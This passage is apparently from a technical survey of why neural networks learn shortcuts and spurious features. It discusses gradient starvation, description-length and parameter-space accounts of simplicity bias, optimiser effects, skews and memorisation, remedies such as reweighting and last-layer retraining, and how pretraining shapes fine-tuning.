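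These results assume a linear network, Gaussian clusters and centres at similar distances, and the result about speed also assumes infinite width. Lim and colleagues therefore tested other networks. In a small convolutional network, the parts of the output with the largest eigenvalues responded to the background in the bird photographs, and to a small patch in the corner of images of digits. They also measured a feature's availability by how closely its labels aligned with the kernel's leading eigenvectors. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, and a network's kernel tends to adapt to what the network is learning, so some alignment was to be expected. The corner patch gave more direct evidence, because its availability rose as they enlarged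 it from 1 pixel to 49.

### Starvation

With squared error and a fixed kernel, progress along one eigenvector doesn't affect progress along the others. Most classifiers use a different loss, cross-entropy, which links them. Code the two classes as +1 and −1, and let the margin *m* be the model's score multiplied by the correct answer, so that a confident correct answer has a large positive margin. The loss on that example is log(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), and its influence on the next training step is proportional to

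1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*m*</sup>).

For logistic loss, the size of the gradient with respect to an example's margin is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Once one feature has brought an example to a margin of 3, the example contributes only about a tenth as much to learning any other feature as it did at a margin of 0.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this result. Suppose that every item in class A is red and a fifth of them also have a stripe, while items in class B have neither. The model scores each item by adding a weight for red if the item is red and a weight for the stripe if it has one. Both weights start at zero. If training takes very small steps, the stripe's weight is only 0.5 when the weight for red reaches 3. The model then gives a new item with a stripe but no red a 62 per cent chance of being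 an A, although every striped item in training was an A. If the model couldn't detect colour, the same amount of training would have raised the stripe's weight to 1.4 and that chance to 81 per cent.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first would lower the fully trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens when a very wide network whose kernel stays fixed is trained with cross-entropy on two overlapping features of unequal strength.

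Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect by training a network to separate two groups of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the groups. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, even though its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

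The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores instead of large weights. If the network is flexible enough, every training example settles at the same margin, where the penalty balances the cross-entropy (about 1.6 for a penalty strength of 0.1). A strong feature can therefore no longer keep raising the margins of its examples.

They tested the penalty on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the colours that went with each class in training mostly went with the other class in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, but this is only partly evidence of starvation. In training, colour agreed with the label 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while shape agreed only 75 per cent of the time because some labels were deliberately wrong, so a model could be expected to favour colour even without starvation. The researchers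 also tuned the method on the test conditions, which is customary for this benchmark but not possible in ordinary use. The network trained with the penalty still used colour. When only colour was available, it followed colour as often as the network trained without the penalty, but less confidently, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

The task was to distinguish blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training examples. A variant of the penalty, with four settings to tune, raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 40 to 83 per cent, while average accuracy fell by three points.

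Lim and colleagues argue that starvation can't be the whole explanation. They show that as the penalty on scores grows, the decision boundary approaches the one squared error would produce, and squared error still gives more weight to features of large clusters.

### Shorter descriptions

An explanation based on data compression compares whole functions instead of following the path of training. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of a data set to someone who already has the inputs. She could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the information needed to correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

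*L*(rule) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *L* is the length of the rule and *p* is the probability that the rule gives to each correct label. The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the full rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. With the shortcut, encoding each label takes a further 0.469 bits on average, compared with one bit if there is no rule and the classes are equally common.

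| Number of examples | No rule | Shortcut | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 147 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 569 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 3,000 | 3,000 bits | 1,507 bits | 1,000 bits |

The shortcut starts to give the shortest total description at about 190 examples, and the full rule overtakes it at about 1,900 (900 ÷ 0.469). If the shortcut were right 99 per cent of the time, the full rule would overtake it at about 11,000 examples. If the shortcut were always right, as colour is for the red squares and blue circles, the full rule would never overtake it.

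In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks switch features at the training-set sizes this theory predicts. To estimate *L* for each feature, they trained networks on versions of the data in which only that feature was informative. They used increasingly large training sets and added up how much worse the predictions for new examples were than those of the final network. A feature that networks learn from few examples therefore has a short description. They then trained networks on data with all the features present and recorded the training-set size at which the networks' main feature changed.

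The images were coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to separate low digits from high ones. In one experiment, colour agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time and the digit's shape always did. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape.

In another experiment, more data made the networks less reliable outside the training conditions. The shape in each image matched its label 85 per cent of the time. Colour alone did not predict the label, because half of the images used one colour code and half used the reverse, but one of 100 random patterns in the right-hand column of each image showed which code applied. With training sets of intermediate size, the networks relied on shape. With enough data to memorise the patterns, they switched to combining pattern and colour, which would fail on images with unfamiliar patterns.

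Across all the variations tested, the predicted and observed switching points were close and had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory, which considers one feature at a time, predicts a sudden switch. All the tests used one kind of small network and the same coloured digits. They show that one can predict which of two features a network will use from how quickly networks learn each one separately, but they don't show that networks prefer rules that are short by some standard independent of the networks.

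### Larger regions of parameter space

Different parameter settings often produce the same function, and some functions result from many more settings than others. To see this in the two-weight model, code both features as ±1 and add a third adjustable number, *b*, to the score:

score = *w*<sub>c</sub> × colour + *w*<sub>s</sub> × shape + *b*.

We draw all three numbers at random from the same bell curve and label an item A if its score is positive. The table shows how often each labelling rule results, both across all draws and among only those that label the red square A and the blue circle B.

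| Label A goes to items that are | Share of all settings | Share of settings that fit the training data |
|---|---|---|
| red | 10.8% | 36% |
| square | 10.8% | 36% |
| red and square | 4.4% | 14% |
| red or square | 4.4% | 14% |

Even without gradient descent, the rules that use one feature are about two and a half times as likely as those that combine two. The rule "A goes to matched items" (red squares and blue circles) doesn't fit the training data, and no setting produces it.

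In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argue that something similar is true of deep networks. The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function it produces. They draw on results from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by program length. These results don't prove that a given map is biased, but they imply that if it is, simpler functions will be more probable. Mingard and colleagues defend a similar view in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

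Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that the bias towards simple functions depends on the architecture and on the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. The small model shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives the label A when the *sine* of the score is positive, and we draw its three numbers from a very wide range. The rule for matched items, which was impossible before, now results from 8.3 per cent of settings, exactly the same share as the rule for red items. So not every network is biased towards simple functions.

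The size of a region of parameter space also can't fully explain what gradient descent does, because gradient descent doesn't draw parameters at random. When colour and shape have the same scale, counting parameter settings makes the colour rule and the shape rule equally likely, but a training run ends with one particular function, which depends on its initial parameters.

### Simple in what sense?

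*Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions when more complex ones also fit, but researchers measure simplicity in different ways. For example, the rule "A if the number of ones is even", applied to strings of 20 ones and zeros, is simple by some measures and complex by others.

| What makes a function simple | How simple the even-number rule is |
|---|---|
| low frequency: the output changes little when the input changes slightly | as complex as possible, since changing any digit changes the answer |
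| low statistical order: averages or pairs of inputs are enough to predict the answer | as complex as possible, since any 19 digits tell us nothing |
| a short program | very simple |
| ease of learning: the network needs few examples | depends on the network and how it trains |
| ease of decoding: a simple classifier can read the answer from the network's layers | depends on the network |

Program length is the exception here, and it also depends on the programming language, as the grue problem showed. Courtois and colleagues' task of filling in outlines also had a short solution, an odd-or-even rule, but their standard image network didn't learn it.

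Evidence for one definition doesn't automatically support the others. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review work on two of them in *Position*. Networks tend to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. They also tend to learn the average difference between classes first, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Similarly, language models first predict words according to how common they are, then learn which pairs of words are common, then which triples. Biderman and colleagues point out that neither tendency is a straightforward generalisation of the other, since one concerns the function the network learns and the other concerns the data.

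They also suggest that networks may really be biased towards patterns that occur unusually often. Low-frequency and low-order patterns would then be favoured because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common. The cluster and stripe examples fit this explanation well, because the favoured feature in each was the more common one. But it can't easily explain why Wolnitza and Dellen's networks preferred dots to symbols, because every training image contained both. Statistical order may explain this preference better, since dots gathered in the centre of an image change the average brightness there, whereas the difference between a plus and a cross presumably lies more in how neighbouring pixels vary together.

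### The choice of optimiser

If a feature's strength determines how soon a network learns it, an optimiser that ignores strength should change the network's preferences. Adam did this in the two-weight model by moving both weights equally. Muon, a newer optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, does something similar for whole layers. The update to a layer is a table of numbers that splits into independent directions of different strengths. Gradient descent moves further in the stronger directions, while Muon moves about the same distance in each.

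*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon in a two-layer linear network. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the directions in the data one at a time, and each takes time proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is its strength. A simplified version of Muon learns them together at the same rate and finishes each in time proportional to √*s*. With strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger direction in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one, while Muon takes twice as long to learn the stronger one.

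The researchers also trained a convolutional network on digits with one added bright pixel whose position indicated the right answer. When the digit and the pixel disagreed in test images, the network mostly followed the digit after ordinary small-batch gradient descent, but mostly followed the pixel after training with Muon. On digits without the pixel, gradient descent reached a higher best accuracy than Muon if the pixel in the training images had been dim, and a lower one if it had been bright. Learning the strongest feature first helps when that feature is the core one but does harm when it is spurious.

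Learning everything at once can also stop a network from finding structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven sources of input, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs that all had to produce the same answers. They trained it on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. When trained with gradient descent, the network also gave the right answers for the other 35, but with the simplified Muon it learned the training combinations perfectly and did poorly on the rest.

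The number of examples in each training step may also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that smaller batches made a network rely less on colour when classifying coloured digits, and that adding noise to the images made it rely more on colour. Their theory treats training examples as players that can train either of two subnetworks, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. It predicts that gradient descent on the full data set favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. But the theory assumes that the two subnetworks exist and don't interfere with each other, so the experiment is better evidence than the theory.

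### Removing a shortcut from view

Hiding the shortcut can also change a network's preference. Language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and at each step they can read everything written so far. A recursive language model instead solves each subproblem in a separate text and passes back only the answer. For example, to calculate add(square(double(2)), 1), it can work out double(2) in a separate text that contains none of the rest of the expression.

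Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small transformers on such expressions, using only the last digit of each result. They compared a recursive model with a chain-of-thought model. The two used the same calculations and architecture, and differed only in how much of the text they could read. With enough data, both became almost perfect on new problems from the same source. On problems whose written-out solutions were 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, the recursive model got 99.6 per cent right and the chain-of-thought model got 14.2 per cent, not much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

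To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one data set, the answer to a deeply nested subproblem always equalled the final answer, so a model could copy it instead of doing the calculation. When the researchers removed this pattern from the test problems, the chain-of-thought model gave the planted answer 92.7 per cent of the time and the right one 7.0 per cent. The recursive model, which couldn't see the planted answer when producing the final one, got 87.3 per cent right. Across six such data sets, the chain-of-thought model got at most 15 per cent right, while the recursive model got at least 86 per cent.

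The chain-of-thought model had enough capacity for the intended rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that reads the whole text can imitate a recursive one with only a few more layers and a constant factor more parameters. They argue that the model failed because copying a visible answer has a shorter description than calculating it and fits the training data equally well. They also prove that if a model finds a rule for the whole text that is shorter than any rule for the subproblem alone, it must get at least one subproblem from training wrong when shown it in isolation.

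The recursive model avoids the shortcut because its design rules it out, just as a convolutional network's design prevents it from using location to tell stars from moons. This requires someone to know in advance which information is irrelevant. The model could still use a misleading cue inside the subproblem.

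## Why do models rely on spurious features when a more reliable one is in the data?

The shortcuts that Yang and colleagues planted were right for every training example, so relying on them caused no training errors. Many spurious features are less reliable, but networks often keep relying on them even though reducing the loss should move the networks towards a more reliable feature. For example, the background of a photograph might match the bird in front of it 90 per cent of the time, while the bird itself always indicates the correct label. A model that uses only the background would then get a tenth of its training examples wrong.

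### An early mistake that training can correct

The correct answer is either +1 or −1, and the core feature always equals it. The spurious feature is either +2 or −2, and its sign matches the correct answer's 90 per cent of the time. As in the colour and shape example, the model is a weighted sum of the two features. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is squared error.

The first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the correct answer. That average is 1 for the core feature and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 for the spurious one. The spurious feature is also twice as large, so after this step it contributes 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 to the output for every 1 from the core feature. When the two disagree, the model follows the spurious feature and gets the answer wrong.

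It recovers with further training. The table gives the scores for an example whose correct answer is +1. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of very small steps.

| Training time | Core weight | Spurious weight | Score if the features agree | Score if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.82 | −0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
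| 5 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Only the weights (1, 0) fit every example, and the exceptions keep producing error until the model gets there.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result about the start of training for very wide networks and simplified data. If the spurious feature matches the label in a share α of the examples, the network at first learns it faster than the core feature when

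β<sub>spur</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>core</sub>,

where the βs are the strengths of the two features. In the example above, strength is the square of a feature's size, and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 is more than 1.

They also looked for this in Waterbirds, a standard data set that places photographed birds on backgrounds from other photographs, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. During training, they showed a ResNet-50 network the whole images, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. Its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds.

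Speed can't explain why the mistake lasts in real networks, since full training removes it from the two-weight model.

### Training that slows down before it finishes

One reason is the loss function. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) deliberately studied easy tasks, in which the core feature is always enough to predict the label and the spurious one takes only two values. The two-weight example is one of these tasks.

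They analysed training with the exponential loss, *e*<sup>−margin</sup>, which, like cross-entropy, keeps rewarding larger margins but by less and less. In the example, the spurious weight rises until the pull of the ordinary examples equals the pull of the exceptions:

0.9 *e*<sup>−2*w*</sup> = 0.1 *e*<sup>2*w*</sup>, so *w* = ¼ ln 9 ≈ 0.55.

The spurious feature then keeps contributing 1.1 to the score however long training lasts. The core weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, so reducing the spurious contribution from a fifth of the core contribution to a tenth takes about 245 times as long. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution generally shrinks in proportion to 1 / ln *t*, and more slowly the more often the spurious feature is right. They call the underlying imbalance in the number of examples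 a statistical skew.

To test whether this happens in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, adding a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and opposed it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no new images, so any change must come from the imbalance. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

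This effect alone often doesn't stop the model from classifying correctly. In the two-weight example, the core contribution soon exceeds 1.1, after which the model classifies even the exceptions correctly. It can still make errors if the spurious feature is stronger, or the core feature weaker, in new cases than in the training data.

### Hard examples and small weights

Even unlimited training can leave a model relying on a spurious feature. When trained with cross-entropy, a linear classifier that can fit the training data gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. In the two-weight example, this classifier ignores the spurious feature, but every training example there shows the core feature equally clearly, which is rarely true of photographs.

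Suppose instead that the core feature always has the right sign but varies in size, and that the spurious feature is +1 or −1. Among the many examples where the two agree, the hardest has a core value of only 0.2. Among the few exceptions, the hardest has a core value of 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest example a margin of 1, and the square of that is 25. With a core weight of 1.67 and a spurious weight of 0.67, both hard examples get a margin of exactly 1:

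- features agree: 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1
- features disagree: 1 × 1.67 − 0.67 = 1

The sum of squares is now 3.2, so the maximum-margin classifier uses these weights. It misclassifies a new example with a core value of 0.2 and a disagreeing spurious feature, because the score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions by core features, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples that way. For a spurious feature of size 1, they prove that its weight lies between

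1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1.

If *r* is 1/16, the spurious weight is at least 0.5. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's score by at least 1, which reduces a margin of 1 to zero or below. If *r* is 1, the weight's upper limit is zero, so the classifier ignores the feature.

On digits and on CIFAR-10, the weights needed grew larger as the number of training examples increased. Nagarajan and colleagues treat this growth as an observation and don't explain it, though they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases. On the easy tasks they define, linear models trained on data with neither skew don't rely on the spurious feature, so the two skews probably cover every way these models can fail on those tasks. They expect real tasks to have other causes of failure.

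According to Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, Puli and colleagues showed in 2023 that the preference for large margins can stop a linear model from using the label even when the label is part of the input.

### Memorising the exceptions

A small extension of the two-weight model shows how that can happen. The model is trained on 100 examples, ten of them exceptions, and the original features still have sizes 1 and 2. Each example also has a private input, which is 10 for that example and zero for all the others. These inputs represent the details that make each photograph unique. The model now has 102 weights and can fit any example by adjusting that example's private weight.

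Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, again ends at the smallest weights that fit all 100 training examples exactly. The core feature gets a weight of 0.33 and the spurious feature 0.22, and the private weights make up the rest of each score. The maximum-margin classifier is the same. The private weights have no effect on a new example, so the model scores 0.76 if the features agree and −0.10 if they disagree. It therefore gets every new exception wrong, even though the core feature is the label itself.

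With 1,000 training examples and 100 exceptions, the weights would be 0.79 and 0.08, and new exceptions would score 0.63. Memorising requires additional weight for each example, whereas one core weight works for all of them.

On new examples from the same source, relying on the spurious feature lowers this model's average squared error from 0.25 to 0.17, but raises the share of examples it misclassifies from zero to one in ten. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a general trade-off of this kind, which implies that spurious correlations can improve performance when conditions stay the same.

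In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in larger models. They divided each data set into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and recorded the error in the group where the model did worst. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network, expanded its output into up to 10,000 random features and trained a linear classifier on them. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, they trained networks of different widths. In both cases, they weighted the training examples so that every group counted equally.

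| Data set and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models large enough to fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks wide enough to fit all the training data | 0% | over 60% |

Larger models had lower average error but did worse on the rare groups. Without the weighting, models of every size did badly on those groups.

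Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In their simulation, relying on the spurious feature requires less memorisation than relying on the core features. The spurious feature matches the label in 90 per cent of 3,000 examples, which leaves 300 to memorise. The core features are noisy, and a model that used them alone would be right about 84 per cent of the time, leaving about 480.

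But in that simulation and its accompanying theorem, the core features are also the less reliable ones, so neither shows a model relying on a spurious feature over a more reliable one. Waterbirds is a better test, because the birds alone are enough for an accurate classifier. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) reports that four kinds of network misclassified only 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of the test images when trained on a version in which the background did not predict the label.

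### Predictivity against availability

Measuring how much reliability a network gives up for ease of use requires varying the two separately. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduces data sets that allow this.

Each example starts with a label *y*, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ*y* and variance 1, so its sign usually matches the label. The match is more frequent when μ is larger, and predictivity is 85 per cent when μ is 1.04 and 90 per cent when μ is 1.28. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

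The program multiplies each of these two numbers by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by a scale factor, then adds the results to make the network's input. Raising a feature's scale makes it more available without changing its predictivity. The program can also pass a feature through several layers of a random network first, which makes the feature harder to recover.

Neither feature is perfectly predictive, so a good classifier may rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, which they found by linear discriminant analysis. When the core number has a predictivity of 90 per cent and the shortcut number 85 per cent, the optimal classifier gives the core number about 2.5 times as much weight.

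They then tested the network on 900 inputs, made from a grid of combinations of the two hidden numbers, and scored its reliance from −1 (it follows only the core feature) to +1 (it follows only the shortcut). Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's, so a positive bias means the network uses the shortcut more than its predictivity justifies.

An eight-layer network trained on 3,200 examples favoured the more available of two equally predictive features. When the shortcut was available enough, the network preferred it even though it was less predictive. The bias was 0.53 in one case. Deeper networks were more biased.

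The clearest contrast was between linear and nonlinear networks. When the two features were equally predictive but the shortcut's scale was 32 times the core feature's, networks with a nonlinear step between layers were more biased towards the shortcut than otherwise identical networks without one. Linear models stayed close to the optimal classifier, which makes sense if they train for long enough. When a feature's values double, a linear model can halve that feature's weight and produce the same outputs, so scale doesn't affect the best linear fit. Scale mattered for the red squares and blue circles only because colour and shape always agreed, so several fits were equally good.

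Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with a fixed kernel. They found no availability bias in linear networks, but networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity favoured the more available feature whenever the product of its scale and μ exceeded the other feature's. If the more available feature had a predictivity of 85 per cent and the other 90 per cent, a scale 1.24 times as large would be enough. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the proof assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the kernel with a quadratic approximation, and even then the first eight derivatives of its measure show no difference between the features.

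The researchers also experimented with images. They represented the two features as a circle and a square whose colours showed the hidden numbers, and made the shortcut more available by enlarging it. ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger object even when the smaller one was more predictive. In Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99 per cent and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or making the background grey made the networks rely more on the birds.

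Paren's experiments, from October 2026, vary availability without changing any scale. Each feature is a string of ones and zeros, and its value depends on whether the number of ones in half of the positions is odd or even. The network has to discover which half. A string of 8 has 70 possible sets of positions and a string of 14 has 3,432, so longer strings are less available. Flipping some of the answers at random lowers predictivity.

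In one test, the input contained five weak features, each right 60 per cent of the time, and one strong feature that was always right. If the weak features make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right only 68 per cent of the time. With 8,000 training examples, a transformer and a simpler fully connected network (MLP) fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally struggled to use the strong feature when its string had 10 or more digits. When training used fresh examples at every step, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse.

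More data doesn't guarantee a switch to the core feature, although the compression account might suggest it does. One reason is that the transformer trained more slowly on varied data. On a single, always reliable string of 18 digits, it reached 76 per cent accuracy on new cases with 8,000 training examples, but only 50 per cent with 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps. When the number of steps grew with the data, it reached perfect accuracy with 80,000 examples.

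In tests with one feature at a time, noise in the labels harmed the MLP more, while longer strings harmed the transformer more. The comparison is uneven because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a different learning rate and different safeguards against overfitting. With two features and at least 80,000 examples, both models learned to use the better feature in every case Paren tried.

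### Is the core feature missing or unused?

A network that ignores the reliable feature may never have learned to detect it, or may detect it without using it. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) argues for the second explanation. Its remedy is to retrain only the last layer, on data in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label.

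Sagawa and colleagues' results for Waterbirds fit this view. They trained only the classifier on top of a fixed image network, so the growing reliance on the background must have come from how the classifier used the network's features. A small classifier got enough information about the birds from the same network to do much better on the rare groups.

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested the question more directly. They trained networks on clean data, in which the shortcut predicted nothing, and on skewed data, in which they had replaced 127 of every 128 images with versions where the shortcut matched the label. They also trained mixed networks, with some layers learning from clean data and the others from skewed data. All the networks learned in parallel, so that every layer could adapt to the others. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, their figures imply these error rates on clean test images:

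| Earlier layers trained on | Last layer trained on | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| clean data | clean data | 2.1% |
| clean data | skewed data | about 2.2% |
| skewed data | clean data | about 7.4% |
| skewed data | skewed data | 18.2% |

Across three data sets and four architectures, retraining the last layer on clean data removed between 67 and 88 per cent of the error that the skew added. So the earlier layers had kept most of the information about the core feature, possibly because these networks had already trained on ImageNet.

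In the second row, however, a last layer trained on skewed data did hardly any harm when the earlier layers had learned from clean data, presumably because the earlier layers didn't make the background easy to use. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that no single layer is responsible. Earlier layers mostly pick up the spurious feature, and later ones mostly lose the core feature. Where a network picks up a spurious feature also depends on the feature. Networks usually picked up a watermark in the corner of an image in earlier layers than they did the link between gender and hair colour. A remedy that freezes particular layers or slows their training may therefore work on one data set and not on another.

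### What the remedies need to know

Each explanation predicts which changes to training should help, so trying those changes also tests the explanation. None of these changes works using the labelled examples alone.

One can balance the groups by giving rare groups more weight in the loss (reweighting) or by discarding examples from the common groups until all are the same size (subsampling). The two methods are not equivalent in a model that can fit every training example. In the model with 102 weights, counting the exceptions nine times as heavily doesn't change the final weights, because they already fit every example. Subsampling to the ten exceptions and ten other examples gives a core weight of 0.17 and a spurious weight of zero.

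Sagawa and colleagues found the same difference in practice. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4 per cent of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best reweighted model, and the two had about the same average error. With subsampling, larger models did better on the rare groups instead of worse. Subsampling corrects the statistical skew, as reweighting does, but it also reduces the geometric skew and removes the advantage of memorising only the exceptions. Reweighting failed in the large models, which suggests that they relied on the spurious feature mainly because of these last two factors.

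Balancing the groups requires knowing in advance which feature is spurious and labelling its value in every training example. Retraining the last layer on balanced data also requires knowing the spurious feature, but fewer examples need labels.

**Invariance penalty methods** train on data from several sources, or domains, and penalise a model whose features would need a different classifier in each one. Suppose the spurious feature of size 2 matches the label 95 per cent of the time in one domain and 85 per cent in another. The best weight for that feature alone is then 0.45 in the first domain and 0.35 in the second, while the best weight for the core feature is 1 in both. Nobody has to identify the spurious feature, but each example's domain must be known. The method also requires that the spurious correlation differ between domains and the core one stay the same.

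These methods have had weak results. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many of them in 2020 and found that ordinary training on the pooled data may do just as well. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude from this that nobody has yet found a substantial improvement, not that ordinary training works. Memorisation may be part of the reason, because a model that perfectly fits every example in every domain already has a classifier that is optimal in all of them, so there is nothing for the penalty to correct.

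Fazla and Hashemi's method treats what a network learns first as spurious, and needs no labels for groups or domains. It first trains a deliberately biased network by giving extra weight to the examples with the lowest loss after each pass through the data. It then trains a second network to learn what the first one missed. The two networks' losses indicate how hard the spurious and core parts of each example are, and the method uses them to choose a smaller training set. They report that ordinary training on the chosen tenth of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33 per cent.

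This supports the idea that the background's early lead matters. But instead of labels, the method relies on the assumption that the feature learned faster is the wrong one. If the core feature were the more available one, the method would treat it as the bias.

If networks overlook the core feature because an easier one is enough, training several networks to use different features should uncover it. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained image networks in successive rounds designed to make them use different features. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained more information about the harder part of the input. In another image test, networks trained to represent examples differently from one another gave better features for new conditions than the same number of networks that differed only in their random initialisation.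 In language modelling, none of the methods Yunis tried did better than varying the random initialisation.

Training for diversity doesn't require knowing in advance which features matter, but it produces several candidates without ranking them. Choosing among them still takes labelled examples from the new conditions, or a person who knows which feature the task is about.

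## How does pretraining change the features a language model uses?

Most of the calculations so far started from small or random weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which can already make one feature much easier to use than another.

### What pretraining leaves in the weights

For example, the two-layer model relied almost entirely on colour when all its weights started at 0.01 and colour had twice the scale of shape.

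Suppose we first pretrain the model on all four items, with labels that follow shape. The two shape weights grow to 1, while the two colour weights stay near 0.01. We then keep the first-layer weights *u*, reset the second-layer weights *v* to zero (much as people attach a new output layer to a pretrained network) and fine-tune on the red squares and blue circles. The shape term in the kernel is now 2,500 times as large as the colour term, and the red circle ends with a score of −1.00, which gives it the label B. Pretraining has made shape the more available feature, even though the fine-tuning examples are the same and colour still has the larger input values.

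Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive the general result for networks of this kind. Fine-tuning ends at the weights that fit every example at the lowest total cost, and each feature has its own cost. If both layers start at the same scale and the output layer resets to zero, the cost depends on

√*k* = 2(*c* + √(*c*² + *b*²)),

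where *b* is the weight that the feature had after pretraining and *c* is the sum of the squares of its two starting weights before pretraining. A larger *k* makes the feature cheaper. For a weight *z* that is small compared with √*k*, the cost is about *z*² / (2√*k*).

With *c* = 0.001, the penalty for giving a feature a weight of 1 is about 3.0 if pretraining didn't use the feature and 0.23 if pretraining gave it a weight of 1. With *c* = 1, the penalties are 0.12 and 0.10, so pretraining hardly matters. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layer let the network reuse its pretrained features while still adjusting them, which helps when the new task needs only some of them. In experiments with image networks and small transformers, the starting weights also affected how well the networks generalised after fine-tuning.

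### Having a feature and preferring it

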